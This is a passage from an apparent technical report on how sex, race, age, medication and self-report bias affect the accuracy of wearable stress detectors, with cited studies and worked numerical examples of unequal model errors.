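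Exclusion also varies by race. *Assessment of skin conductance in African American and Non–African American participants* (Kredlow et al., 2017) re-examined five datasets from four laboratories. Of the African American participants, 24.3% met the criteria for exclusion, compared with 14.3% of the others. The figure for African Americans ranged from zero to 48.3% across the samples, so it depends on the laboratory as well as the person. African American participants' conductance levels were also 0.58 standard deviations lower early in the experiments.

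Suppose a study recruits 20 African Americans and 80 other people and excludes them at these rates. About 15 and 69 remain, so the African American share falls only from 20% to 18%. The larger problem is that the study loses the people with the weakest signals. A stress model fitted to the remaining data has little information about such people, even though they can still buy a watch that uses it.

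A person can feel or learn something and still have a weak skin response. Jaswetz (2025) found that people with weak skin responses to a threatening picture tended to show more slowing of the heart. Some people whom the usual rule would label non-learners based on their skin response had therefore learned the threat. The heart slows under some kinds of threat because parasympathetic activity increases, and skin conductance doesn't reflect this because only sympathetic nerves control the sweat glands.

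A fixed threshold can make people look like non-responders. Suppose two people's responses are both 2% of their conductance level. At a level of 10 microsiemens, the response is 0.2, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. At a level of 2, it is 0.04, and the software counts no response. Kleckner, Wormwood and colleagues (2021) warn that software with a fixed threshold may therefore count more responses in groups with higher conductance levels. Their alternative, a threshold that adjusts to the person's conductance when each response begins, lets researchers keep more participants.

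### Skin properties and social causes

The lower skin conductance of Black participants could come from the skin, from the effects of living conditions on the nervous system, or from both. *Whose Signals Are Being Amplified* (Bradford, DeFalco and colleagues, 2022) reviews possible physical causes, including the number of active sweat glands, the thickness of the outer skin, the salt content of sweat and skin temperature. Most of the studies are decades old and compared racial categories without measuring how these features varied from person to person. The paper concludes that no one has clearly shown that these features explain the difference in EDA. Skin colour is not an obvious cause, since the electrodes use current rather than light.

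Data on these differences are scarce because few laboratories describe their volunteers' skin. Bradford and colleagues checked 1,315 studies in *Psychophysiology*, the field's main journal, and found that only 13.8% reported race or ethnicity. None of the studies they checked there or in two clinical journals reported skin colour.

The main social explanation is that chronic stress from discrimination or poverty may make people less physiologically aroused at rest. Harnett, Fani and colleagues (2023), in *Structural inequities contribute to racial/ethnic differences in neurophysiological tone*, tested this in Americans who had been in an emergency department about two weeks earlier, after events such as car crashes and assaults. The volunteers learned that a blue square predicted a blast of air to the throat. Black participants' skin conductance levels were 0.69 standard deviations lower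 than White participants', but the groups' responses during the learning task did not differ significantly. The bell-curve calculation used above for women and men gives an overlap of about 73% between the two groups' conductance levels.

Harnett and colleagues tested whether education, employment, income, marital status, earlier trauma and neighbourhood deprivation explained the racial differences they found. Together, these factors accounted for part of the difference in the startle reflex, but not for the difference in skin conductance level (p = 0.72 for the indirect effect). A social cause is still possible, because they did not measure discrimination directly. They also cite earlier work that linked Black participants' smaller skin responses to more negative life experiences.

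Climate may also explain part of the gap. Harnett and colleagues could not adjust for testing site because race and site overlapped too closely in their sample. If the sites differed in humidity or temperature, some of the gap could have the same cause as the gap between San Juan and Boston.

Bradford and colleagues recommend keeping even the smallest signals and recording both physical features and life experiences. They also warn against simply adjusting for the resting level. If discrimination lowers arousal, the adjustment would remove a real effect along with any error from the equipment.

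### What affects an optical pulse reading

Skin colour affects PPG more directly. Watches generally use green light, and melanin, the pigment in the outer skin, absorbs some of it on the way in and again on the way out. Suppose 1,000 units of light return from a pale wrist and ten vary with the pulse. If darker skin lets half as much light through in each direction, 250 units return and 2.5 vary with the pulse. With one unit of electronic noise, the pulse signal falls from ten times the noise to two and a half times. A brighter light can make up the loss but drains the battery faster.

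A brighter lamp does much less to correct errors caused by movement. When the watch shifts on the arm, the returning light can change more than it does with a heartbeat. Melanin dims the light, which shrinks both changes by roughly the same proportion. Repetitive movement causes another error, called signal crossover, in which the software mistakes the rhythm of the wearer's steps for the pulse.

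In *Electronic Design for Wearables Devices Addressed from a Gender Perspective*, Romero-Perales, Sainz-de-Baranda Andujar and López-Ongil (2023) list movement, signal crossover, skin type and tattoos as causes of inaccuracy. They also ask whether women's and men's daily routines involve different movements. If so, a watch could be less accurate for one group even if both had identical skin and hearts.

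Watch fit and blood flow through the skin (perfusion) also affect the optical pulse signal. A watch may not sit flat on a narrow wrist, which lets in daylight and allows the sensor to slide. Body fat can put more tissue between the light source and the pulsing vessels. Cold narrows the vessels in the skin and weakens the signal. Sympathetic nerves also narrow these vessels during stress, so the pulse can become harder to read during the stress that a detector is meant to detect.

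### Skin tone and heart rate accuracy

Pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, are less accurate on average in people with darker skin. This does not necessarily apply to heart rate readings. An oximeter compares how much red and infrared light the blood absorbs, so anything that affects one more than the other can bias the oxygen estimate. Heart rate depends only on the timing of the pulses, so a weaker signal does not change the reading as long as the software can still find each pulse.

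Direct tests of heart rate sensing have produced conflicting results. *Accuracy in Wrist-Worn, Sensor-Based Measurements of Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure in a Diverse Cohort* (Shcherbina, Mattsson and colleagues, 2017) tested seven devices on 60 volunteers. Errors were larger in people with darker skin, larger wrists or a higher body mass index.

*Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* used a more balanced sample of skin tones. Its 53 volunteers included seven to ten people in each of the six categories of the Fitzpatrick scale, the standard scale of skin pigmentation. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by skin tone. Accuracy differed between devices, and errors were about 30% larger during activity than at rest.

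This null result makes a very large effect unlikely, but the study could have missed a moderate one. With seven people in the lightest category and ten in the darkest, a comparison of the two would reliably detect only a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. A trend across all 53 people is easier to detect, but the correlation would still need to be at least about 0.38 for a study of this size to detect it 80% of the time.

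A systematic review by Koerber, Khan and colleagues (2023), *Accuracy of Heart Rate Measurement with Wrist-Worn Wearable Devices in Various Skin Tones*, found only ten relevant studies. Four reported lower accuracy on darker skin, four found no effect and two had mixed results. The devices, activities and samples varied, so the disagreement may partly reflect differences between products. For average heart rate at rest, skin tone probably matters less than movement or device, but a buyer with dark skin would still need test results for the particular watch.

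### Why heart rate variability needs its own test

Researchers have tested the accuracy of heart rate variability (HRV) by skin tone much less often than that of heart rate. Finding no skin tone difference in heart rate accuracy doesn't show that HRV is equally accurate across skin tones. HRV depends on small differences between successive heartbeat intervals, so timing errors that hardly affect average heart rate can distort HRV badly.

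Suppose a sensor places each beat slightly too early or too late, with independent errors whose standard deviation is σ. Each successive difference in RMSSD involves three beat times, and the middle one counts twice. The error therefore has a variance of σ² + 4σ² + σ², or 6σ², which gives

measured RMSSD ≈ √(true RMSSD² + 6σ²)

In the earlier example of one person's heartbeats, RMSSD fell from 31 milliseconds at rest to 12 under stress, a drop of 61%. With timing errors of 10 milliseconds, a watch would show about 40 and 27, a drop of about 31%. The same errors would change the average heart rate over 30 seconds by less than a tenth of a beat a minute. If a watch timed heartbeats less precisely on darker skin, it would overestimate those wearers' HRV and underestimate their reaction to stress.

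American studies have found higher resting HRV in Black adults than in White adults. Noise in a watch's pulse timing would also raise its HRV reading, so only a simultaneous ECG can show whether a higher reading reflects a real difference in HRV or sensor error.

### Age and medication

Age has a large and well-established effect on HRV. Parasympathetic control of the heart weakens with age, so heart rate varies less with breathing. Umetani, Singer and colleagues (1998), in *Twenty-Four Hour Time Domain Heart Rate Variability and Heart Rate*, recorded 260 healthy people aged 10 to 99. By the sixth decade of life, average RMSSD had fallen to 47% of its level in the second. An RMSSD of 20 milliseconds might therefore be normal for a relaxed 60-year-old but low for a 20-year-old.

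The same percentage drop in RMSSD is also smaller in milliseconds for people who start lower. If stress cuts RMSSD by 61% in two people, one who starts at 31 milliseconds loses 19 and one who starts at 15 loses nine. A model that detects stress by a fixed drop in milliseconds will miss more of the second person's stress. Age also complicates comparisons by sex, because sex differences in heart rate and HRV are larger in younger people, according to Romero-Perales and colleagues.

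Reactivity also changes with age, in different directions for different signals. *Are Older Adults Less or More Physiologically Reactive?* (2010), a meta-analysis by Uchino, Birmingham and Berg, found that older adults had smaller rises in heart rate but larger rises in systolic blood pressure during emotional tasks. A watch that records only the pulse could therefore miss much of an older person's response.

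Skin responses also tend to be smaller in older people. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that older participants' skin responses differed less between threat and safety. In *Face in collision*, which used pictures of approaching faces, children's skin responses averaged 0.21 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.11 for adults. Most of the experiments above tested young adults, so there is little information about wrist skin conductance in people over 60.

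Some apparent effects of age may be due to medication. Beta blockers, prescribed for high blood pressure, irregular heartbeats and other conditions, weaken the effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline on the heart. They lower the resting heart rate and reduce its rise under stress, much as age does. Suppose stress adds 12 beats a minute in people of any age who take no medication, but only six in people on beta blockers. If 30% of the older group and 2% of the younger group take them, the average rises will be 10.2 and 11.9, and age will seem to reduce the response even though medication causes the whole difference.

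Unlike aging, beta blockers tend to raise HRV. A low heart rate response combined with fairly high HRV might therefore point to the drug, although neither reading is proof. Drugs that block acetylcholine, such as some older antidepressants and bladder medicines, can lower HRV. They can also reduce sweating, because the sympathetic nerves that control the sweat glands release acetylcholine. Someone who takes one may therefore have a weak signal on both sensors.

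Researchers often deal with medication by excluding the people who take it. The optical heart rate experiment with 53 volunteers left out anyone on drugs that affect heart rate, which is sensible for testing a sensor but provides no evidence about those users. Adjusting a stress score for age would not solve the problem either, because a 30-year-old who takes beta blockers to prevent migraines would still get the same threshold as other 30-year-olds, even though the drug weakens the heart's response to adrenaline.

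## Self-reported stress and what it does to training labels

Women report more stress than men in most large surveys. If they really are more stressed, a model that learns this difference from people's own ratings is correct. But if men are just as stressed and report less of it, the model may underestimate men's stress, and testing it against the same ratings will not reveal the error.

### How large the difference is

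Many surveys use the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS), which dates from 1983. Respondents rate how often in the past month they felt, for example, nervous and stressed, from 0 for "never" to 4 for "very often". The original has 14 items, and shorter versions have ten and four. Researchers reverse the scores for positive items, such as feeling "on top of things", before adding up all the scores.

*Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* (Pineda-Cabrera, López-Guerra and Ocampo-Vásquez, 2026) reports PSS-10 scores from 16,074 people. Women scored 0.56 standard deviations higher than men, based on the published means and spreads. The paper's η² of 0.152 would imply a difference of about 0.85, which does not fit those figures. The researchers recruited online, partly through webinars for World Mental Health Day, so the volunteers may not be typical of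 Ecuador.

Other surveys found smaller differences. *Measuring stress in Australia* analysed answers from 3,857 adults in 2004–06, and *Gender differences in autonomic and psychological stress responses among educators* (Calderón-García, Álvarez-Gallardo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed teachers and lecturers in Spain. *Factor structure and psychometric properties of the trier inventory for chronic stress* found the smallest differences, in a representative sample of about 2,300 Germans. Women scored higher on four of the questionnaire's nine scales, by only 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations.

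Laboratory results are mixed on whether women report more stress than men. In *Differences in Neural Recovery From Acute Stress Between Cortisol Responders and Non-responders*, Dimitrov, Demin and colleagues (2018) gave volunteers in a brain scanner a task much like Henze and colleagues' task, with disapproving experimenters on live video. Women reported more negative feelings than men. Women also reported more stress in *Displacement Behaviour Is Associated with Reduced Stress Levels among Men*, which used the TSST. But *Impact of self-esteem and sex on stress reactions* found no sex difference in 80 students' ratings after timed arithmetic, and *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* found none among 128 women and 35 men. Henze and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also found no sex difference in the experiments described earlier.

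| Sample and measure | Women | Men | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuadorian adults, PSS, 0–40 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 0.56 |
| Australian adults, five PSS items, 0–20 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 0.28 |
| Spanish educators, PSS, 0–16 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 0.34 |
| Spanish educators, stress from teaching, 0–10 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 0.40 |
| Brain scanner experiment, negative feelings | 10.7 | 8.9 | 0.46 |
| Simulated medical consultation, stress rating | 57.0 | 61.3 | −0.17 (not significant) |

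### Why women might report more

Women may report more stress because they face more stressors. PSS scores are poor evidence on this, because they depend only loosely on what has happened to a person. *A psychometric evaluation of the Swedish translation of the Perceived Stress Scale* (Rozental, Forsström and Johansson, 2023) gives a correlation with stressful life events of between 0.17 and 0.49 in the original American samples and 0.09 among 87 Swedish students. However, women's and men's circumstances do differ in some of the surveys. Among the Spanish educators, 49% of the women but 33% of the men taught in early childhood or primary education, so part of the difference in scores could be due to their jobs.

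Everyone in an experiment faces the same stressor, so differences in exposure cannot explain why women reported more stress in two of the experiments above. Women may have felt the stress more strongly. In the brain scanner experiment, women who reported more negative feelings also had larger overall rises in cortisol (a correlation of 0.52), which suggests that their ratings did not just reflect how they tend to answer such questions. The TSST experiment found no sex difference in heart rate response, but this is only weak evidence that women did not feel more stress, since people with the same heart rate can feel very different things.

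Men may also be less willing to admit stress. *Measuring stress in Australia* attributes some of its results to gender roles that encourage men to appear confident and hide distress. Among respondents at the same overall level on the relevant part of the scale, women more often reported being upset or nervous, while men more often reported being on top of things. This pattern fits the explanation, but the survey did not measure willingness to report stress. The same pattern could also appear if women and men understand "nervous" differently.

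### Whether equal scores mean equal stress

Psychologists call a questionnaire measurement invariant if people with the same underlying stress have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A simple model of one item is

answer = τ + λ × stress + error

where λ is how strongly the answer depends on stress and τ is the answer expected when stress is zero. If λ differs between women and men, a one-point rise in the answer means a different rise in stress for each. If only τ differs, changes are comparable but averages are not. Suppose λ is 0.5 for everyone, but τ is 1.0 for women and 0.7 for men. A woman and a man whose stress is 2 will give average answers of 2.0 and 1.7, although they are equally stressed.

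To test this, researchers first fit the model with separate values for each group, then force λ to be equal across groups, and then τ as well. At each step they check how much worse the model fits, often with the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1. By a common rule, a drop of more than 0.010 means the groups differ.

Results for the PSS conflict. In Ecuador, Pineda-Cabrera and colleagues found that forcing λ to be equal for women and men lowered the index by 0.012, just over the limit, and that another fit measure also exceeded its limit. They therefore advise caution in comparing women's and men's scores. Their model did not fit well even before this step, so the failure may not be due to gender alone. *Factor Structure of the 10-Item Perceived Stress Scale and Measurement Invariance* reports falls of 0.003 and 0.008 among Chinese adolescents, and *Factor structure and psychometric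 properties of the Perceived Stress Scale* reports changes of only 0.001 among Russian adolescents. Rozental and colleagues instead checked each item separately and found no gender bias among 793 Swedish students.

The Australian analysis is the most useful because it estimates how much biased items contribute to the difference between women's and men's stress scores. On its five-item scale, women endorsed two items more than equally stressed men did, one about being upset by something unexpected and one about feeling "nervous or stressed". Correcting for these items reduced the difference from 1.07 points to 0.67, or from about 0.28 standard deviations to 0.18, so the bias accounted for 37% of the difference. Rozental and colleagues cite a Danish study that found bias in the same two items.

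This matters for wearables because developers often collect labels with a single question. A typical wording is "I feel stressed right now", which is close to the "nervous or stressed" item that showed the strongest gender bias in Australia. That item also had the largest gender difference of the ten items in Ecuador, where women averaged 2.3 and men 1.3, and it accounts for about a quarter of the difference in total scores. A developer with only one question cannot test for this bias, because the test compares items.

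Even a full questionnaire cannot rule out under-reporting. If men marked every item slightly lower than they felt, no item would stand out, and they would appear less stressed in the analysis. The 0.67-point difference that remained in Australia could therefore still partly reflect reluctance to report. *Measuring stress in Australia* calls this difference real, but the method cannot show that it is.

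### When reports and bodies disagree

Physiological measures often don't match self-reported stress. Calderón-García and colleagues recorded the Spanish educators' heartbeats for at least six minutes as they sat quietly. Women had reported more stress than men, but their average RMSSD was higher (56.6 milliseconds against 43.9), and researchers usually read higher HRV as a sign of better recovery and less stress. However, women's hearts beat faster, at 77.7 beats a minute against 69.5, which on its own would suggest more stress.

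The RMSSD result may depend on a few unusual recordings. Women's values varied about twice as much as men's, and another measure of short-term variability, the share of successive heartbeat intervals that differ by more than 50 milliseconds, was nearly the same in both groups. Women's maximum heart rate averaged 104 beats per minute during quiet sitting, with a standard deviation of 36, so the software may have misread some beats, which would raise RMSSD. The recording also covered only a few minutes, while the PSS covers a month.

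In the same data, people with higher RMSSD reported less stress, as expected, but women reported more stress than men with the same RMSSD and anxiety. A single formula that converts RMSSD into a stress rating would therefore underestimate the stress women report. The exact figures are uncertain because the analysis seems to include all 235 educators, although only 169 completed the questionnaires.

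Two kinds of self-report can also disagree. Pérez Alcalde, Giménez and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological profile and heart rate variability in adults with self-perceived chronic stress*, recruited 54 people who said they had been stressed for at least six months. Yet a third of them had low PSS scores. HRV, averaged over a week of morning and evening recordings, did not differ significantly between people with low, moderate, high and very high scores. The study had only three people in the highest group and 13 men overall, so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

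### Smartwatch scores and felt stress

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of smartwatch stress scores with felt stress. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch for 85 days and rated "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7 four times a day. Every three minutes, the watch calculated a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, HRV and movement. Among the 730 students with enough data, a one-point rise in a student's rating was associated with a 0.49-point rise in the watch's score, so the difference between the lowest and highest ratings would be about three points out of 100. The standardised association was 0.026, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it was negative for many students.

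The association did not differ significantly between women and men, but this is hardly reassuring because the score was almost unrelated to felt stress in both groups. The students reported little stress on average (2.4 out of 7), and the study excluded people with moderate or severe depression, which may have weakened the association. Leiden University (2025) quotes one of the researchers, who said the watch data are "clearly not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress".

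*Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, 2025) found that Garmin's stress score differed significantly between rest and mentally stressful tasks in a laboratory study of 60 people. But the score only marginally predicted how stressed participants felt, and heart rate predicted this better. A developer could therefore report good or poor performance for the same score, depending on whether the labels came from the task or from participants' own ratings.

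Excitement also raises the heart rate, which is part of the problem. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* summarises a study by van der Mee and colleagues, which found that Garmin's score was associated with intense positive moods but not with intense negative ones.

Other devices have similar limits. *Can heart rate variability data from the Apple Watch electrocardiogram quantify stress?* found significant but weak correlations between HRV data and self-reported stress. Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, followed 39 adults who wore Whoop wristbands for three months. Overnight HRV averaged 63.5 milliseconds for days when they reported stress and 63.1 for other days. HRV was about 12 milliseconds lower with alcohol, so the wristband did register other influences. However,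 the analysis pooled everyone's days without separating differences between people from changes within a person. If people with high HRV reported stress more often, pooling could have hidden a real drop on their stressful days. PepsiCo funded the study and employed its researchers.

### How under-reporting changes measured accuracy

An invented example shows how unequal reporting affects a test of a stress detector. Suppose women and men are both stressed in 30% of hours, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for true stress in both groups. In 1,000 hours from either group, 300 are stressful, and the detector flags 240 of them. It correctly leaves 630 of the other 700 unflagged. Its true accuracy is therefore (240 + 630) / 1,000, or 0.87, for both groups.

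Women report every stressed hour, so their measured accuracy is also 0.87. Men report only two thirds, or 200 hours, and the other 100 are labeled "unstressed". If the detector is equally good at finding reported and unreported stress, it flags 160 of the 200 reported hours and 80 of the 100 unreported ones. Those 80 correct detections count as false alarms, while the 20 unreported hours it missed count as correct. Men's measured accuracy is (160 + 630 + 20) / 1,000, or 0.81.

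| In 1,000 hours | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, labelled stressed | 240 | 160 |
| Not flagged, labelled stressed | 60 | 40 |
| Flagged, labelled unstressed | 70 | 150 |
| Not flagged, labelled unstressed | 630 | 650 |
| Measured sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured specificity | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Measured accuracy | 0.87 | 0.81 |

No analysis of these flags and labels can reveal the mistake. Suppose instead that men report their stress honestly, that they are stressed in only 20% of hours, and that the detector's specificity for them really is 0.81. The men's column would be exactly the same, but the remedy would be a better detector rather than better labels.

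Under-reporting can also hide a real difference in accuracy. If the detector's true specificity for men were 0.98, its true accuracy would be 0.93 for men and 0.87 for women, but under-reporting would lower men's measured accuracy to 0.87 as well. The size of the distortion depends on which stressful hours men leave out. If they omit mainly mild stress, which the detector also tends to miss, fewer correct detections will count as false alarms.

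Training on such labels can create a real difference between groups. For any set of signals, the probability that a man reports stress is two thirds of the probability that he is stressed. With a threshold of 0.5, a model fitted only to men's reports would therefore flag an hour only when the true probability of stress was at least 0.75 (0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5), while a model fitted to women's reports would flag it at 0.5. More of men's stressed hours would go unflagged, even if their bodies responded exactly as women's did. A shared model could have a similar effect if it received the user's sex as an input or could partly infer it from resting heart rate.

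### Why task labels do not settle the matter

Task labels don't depend on people's willingness to report stress, but they assume that the task stressed everyone equally. In the experiment by Dimitrov and colleagues, cortisol rose by more than 2.5 nanomoles per litre in 26 of 36 men (72%) but only 21 of 49 women (43%). This agrees with the larger average rise in men described earlier. The label "stressed" would be wrong for more women than men if judged by cortisol, but it might be wrong for more men if judged by reported feelings, because women reported more negative feelings during the task.

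Unequal responses to a task also distort measured accuracy. Suppose a task stresses 90% of men and 70% of women, and the detector again has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for both. It will flag 73% of men's task periods (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 59% of women's (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1). If every task period is labeled as stress, the detector will seem much less sensitive for women, although it detects actual stress equally well in both groups.

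The group for which a detector looks worse can therefore depend on the kind of label used, so an audit should not rely on only one kind. Agreement between the two would be stronger evidence, but not proof, because a group could both respond less to laboratory tasks and report less of its stress in daily life.

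## How one model for everyone produces unequal errors

A stress model can be less accurate for one group even if its developers never use sex, age or race as an input. This can happen when groups differ in the resting level of a signal, in how strongly it responds to stress, or in whether it rises or falls. The invented examples below compare women and men, but the arithmetic is the same for any two groups.

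### How training weighs each group

The simplest detector calculates a score f(x) from a person's signals x and flags stress when the score is above a threshold t. Developers choose f and t to minimise the average loss on the training data, where the loss is a penalty for error. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, the average loss is the error rate. With two groups,

average loss = p × men's average loss + (1 − p) × women's average loss

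where p is the share of the training data that comes from men. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the same sum for any number of groups. Small groups contribute less to it, so they tend to end up with higher losses.

WESAD includes 12 men and three women, so men supply 80% of the data if everyone contributes equally. Suppose a change to the model would lower men's error rate by one percentage point and raise women's by three. The average error rate would fall by 0.2 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3), so training would favour the change.

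The way a model is penalized for errors in training also affects how unequal its errors are. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a model that has to give one answer to two groups, whose correct answers are −1 and 1. Suppose 60% of the data come from the group at −1. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best single answer is −0.2. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best answer is −1, which is correct for the majority and off by 2 for the minority, and it would still be −1 if the majority were only 51%.

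Retraining can make unequal errors worse, because people who get poor results may stop using the product and no longer supply data. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this with two groups that started with equal size and similar accuracy. Small random differences grew with each round of retraining, and after 500 rounds hardly any data came from one of the groups.

### Different resting heart rates

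Suppose men's heart rates average 70 beats a minute at rest and 82 under stress, and women's average 76 and 88. A gap of six beats is realistic, since the brain stimulation experiment and the survey of Spanish educators found gaps of about seven and eight. Suppose also that everyone of the same sex has the same averages, that readings vary around them in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and that half of all periods are stressful. Then

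sensitivity = Φ((stress average − t) / 5)

specificity = Φ((t − resting average) / 5)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) gives a general version of this formula for models that add up many weighted signals.

A threshold of 76 is midway between men's resting and stressed averages, 1.2 standard deviations from each, so sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all 0.885 for men. But 76 is also women's resting average, so the detector wrongly flags half of their resting periods. It detects 99% of their stress, and its accuracy for women is 0.746.

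A threshold of 76 would be best only if all the training data came from men. With 80% men, the best threshold is about 77, and accuracy is 0.880 for men and 0.783 for women. With equal numbers of men and women, the best threshold is 79, and accuracy is 0.845 for both.

However, a detector can be equally accurate for two groups and still make very different errors in each. At 79, the detector catches 96% of women's stress but 73% of men's, and it wrongly flags 27% of women's resting periods but 4% of men's. It therefore fails equalised odds, a common fairness condition that requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in each group.

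Subtracting each person's resting heart rate removes the problem. Both groups then average 0 at rest and 12 under stress, and a threshold of 6 gives an accuracy of 0.885 for both, which raises accuracy for women without lowering it for men. The method requires a good estimate of the resting rate. If the estimate for one person is three beats per minute too high, accuracy for that person drops to 0.845 because the detector misses more of the stress.

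### Different reactions to stress

Now suppose the detector already subtracts resting heart rates, but stress adds 12 beats in men and only 8 in women. This gap is illustrative, since Brindle and colleagues found no such average difference in heart rate across many laboratory studies. With a threshold of 6 beats, specificity is still 0.885 for both groups, but sensitivity is 0.885 for men and 0.655 for women. Accuracy is 0.885 for men and 0.770 for women.

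Giving women their own threshold helps surprisingly little. Their best threshold is 4, midway between their averages of 0 and 8. It raises their sensitivity to 0.788 but lowers their specificity to the same figure, so their accuracy rises only from 0.770 to 0.788. About five sixths of the gap remains. With the best threshold for a group,

accuracy = Φ(rise / (2 × standard deviation))

and the threshold doesn't appear in this formula. Women's stress is harder to detect because an eight-beat rise stands out less from ordinary variation than a 12-beat rise.

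| Invented example | Threshold | Men: sensitivity, specificity, accuracy | Women: sensitivity, specificity, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw heart rate, all training data from men | 76 | 0.885, 0.885, 0.885 | 0.992, 0.500, 0.746 |
| Raw heart rate, 80% from men | 77 | 0.841, 0.919, 0.880 | 0.986, 0.579, 0.783 |
| Raw heart rate, half from men | 79 | 0.726, 0.964, 0.845 | 0.964, 0.726, 0.845 |
| Change from rest, equal rises | 6 | 0.885, 0.885, 0.885 | 0.885, 0.885, 0.885 |
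| Change from rest, smaller rise in women | 6 | 0.885, 0.885, 0.885 | 0.655, 0.885, 0.770 |
| The same, with separate thresholds | 6 for men, 4 for women | 0.885, 0.885, 0.885 | 0.788, 0.788, 0.788 |

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available signals. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the extra error from a model that is too simple to fit the group. Variance is the extra error that arises because the model depends on the particular sample it was trained on. In the example, women's error rate at a threshold of 6 is 0.230, of which 0.212 is noise. The other 0.018 is bias, because it comes from making both groups share a threshold.

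Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a developer can equalise the errors only by taking additional measurements or by making the model worse than it could be. For example, women's stress would be as easy to detect as men's if the standard deviation of women's readings fell from 5 to 3.3, which a better sensor or a longer recording might achieve.

Recruiting more women would not close the accuracy gap. With equal numbers of women and men in the training data, the best shared threshold is about 5, and accuracy is still 0.880 for men and 0.784 for women. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found the same kind of gap in real, balanced datasets when one group was harder to predict. Commonly used models widened the gap because they learn simple patterns at the expense of complex ones.

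### Signals that move in opposite directions

A signal could also rise under stress in one group and fall in the other. A possible example is sample entropy, which measures how irregular the heartbeat is, based on how often two similar stretches of a recording stay similar when each is extended by one value. In the arithmetic contest described earlier, Adjei and colleagues found that sample entropy fell by 13 to 20% in the men and rose by 4 to 9% in the women, but the experiment was small and the result may well not hold elsewhere.

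Suppose a signal averages 0 at rest in both groups, but under stress it rises by 8 in women and falls by 8 in men, again with a standard deviation of 5. A detector that flags values above 4 has an accuracy of 0.788 for women but only 0.398 for men, which is worse than chance, because it catches fewer than 1% of men's stressful periods. If the detector flags values below −4 instead, the two accuracies swap.

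Many models multiply each signal by a weight and add up the results. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show how one such model combines the weights that would suit two groups separately. For a single signal and a squared-error loss, their formula becomes

w = (p × sₘ × wₘ + (1 − p) × s_w × w_w) / (p × sₘ + (1 − p) × s_w)

where wₘ and w_w are the best weights for men and women, and sₘ and s_w are the averages of the squared signal in each group. In ordinary training, p is again men's share of the data, although a developer can choose a different value.

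Suppose the best weight is −1 for men and +1 for women, and the signal is equally large in both groups. With equal numbers of men and women, the shared weight is 0, so the signal doesn't affect the stress score even though it is informative about everyone. With 80% men, the shared weight is −0.6, which has the right sign for men but lowers women's stress scores when they are stressed.

Even when two groups are equal in size, the one with the larger signal has more influence on the model. In the experiments described earlier, men's skin conductance on the palm averaged nearly twice women's, so men's squared values might be about four times as large. If so, a model of this type fitted to raw conductance from equal numbers of women and men would behave as if 80% of the data came from men.

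Small errors in estimating the weights can also shift loss from one group to the other while barely changing the average. In the example with equal numbers, suppose chance variation in the data makes the weight 0.1 instead of 0. If the average squared signal is 1, women's loss falls by 0.19 and men's rises by 0.21. The average loss rises by 0.01, so a developer who tracked only the average would probably not notice the shift.

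### When a model can infer a person's sex

A more flexible model, such as XGBoost, can use different rules for different people. It could treat a rise in the signal as stress when other features are typical of women, and a fall as stress when those features are typical of men, without needing the person's sex as an input.

How well this works depends on how accurately the model can infer sex from the other features. In the earlier calculation, one measurement with a medium sex difference allowed a correct guess about 60% of the time. If a model inferred sex this well and then applied the rule for that sex to the signal above, its accuracy would be 0.632 (0.6 × 0.788 + 0.4 × 0.398). If it inferred sex correctly 95% of the time, its accuracy would be 0.769, close to the 0.788 it could reach if it were given everyone's sex. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proves more generally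 that, when a model sorts people into groups without demographic data, the difference between the inferred and real groups puts an upper limit on how far it falls short of a model given the real groups.

With enough data, a model can infer sex from the pulse almost perfectly. *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023) used about 20 million one-minute pulse recordings from 141,000 Apple Watch users. The resulting model distinguished women from men with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993, compared with 0.951 for ECG recordings. The researchers rescaled every recording to the same average and spread, so the model must have relied on the pulse's shape and timing, not its overall strength. They also combined all of a person's recordings before classifying that person, so a single short recording would probably reveal less.

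Stress datasets are far smaller. In leave-one-subject-out testing on WESAD, a model tested on one of the three women has only two other women in its training data. Each contributes thousands of heartbeats, but two people are too few to separate features typical of women from individual differences. Developers with little data also tend to choose simpler models, which are less likely to fit individual differences but also less able to learn separate rules for different groups.

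Subtracting each person's resting heart rate corrects for differences in resting level, but it also removes one of the clues to the person's sex. This could make it harder for a model to handle signals that move in opposite directions in men and women.

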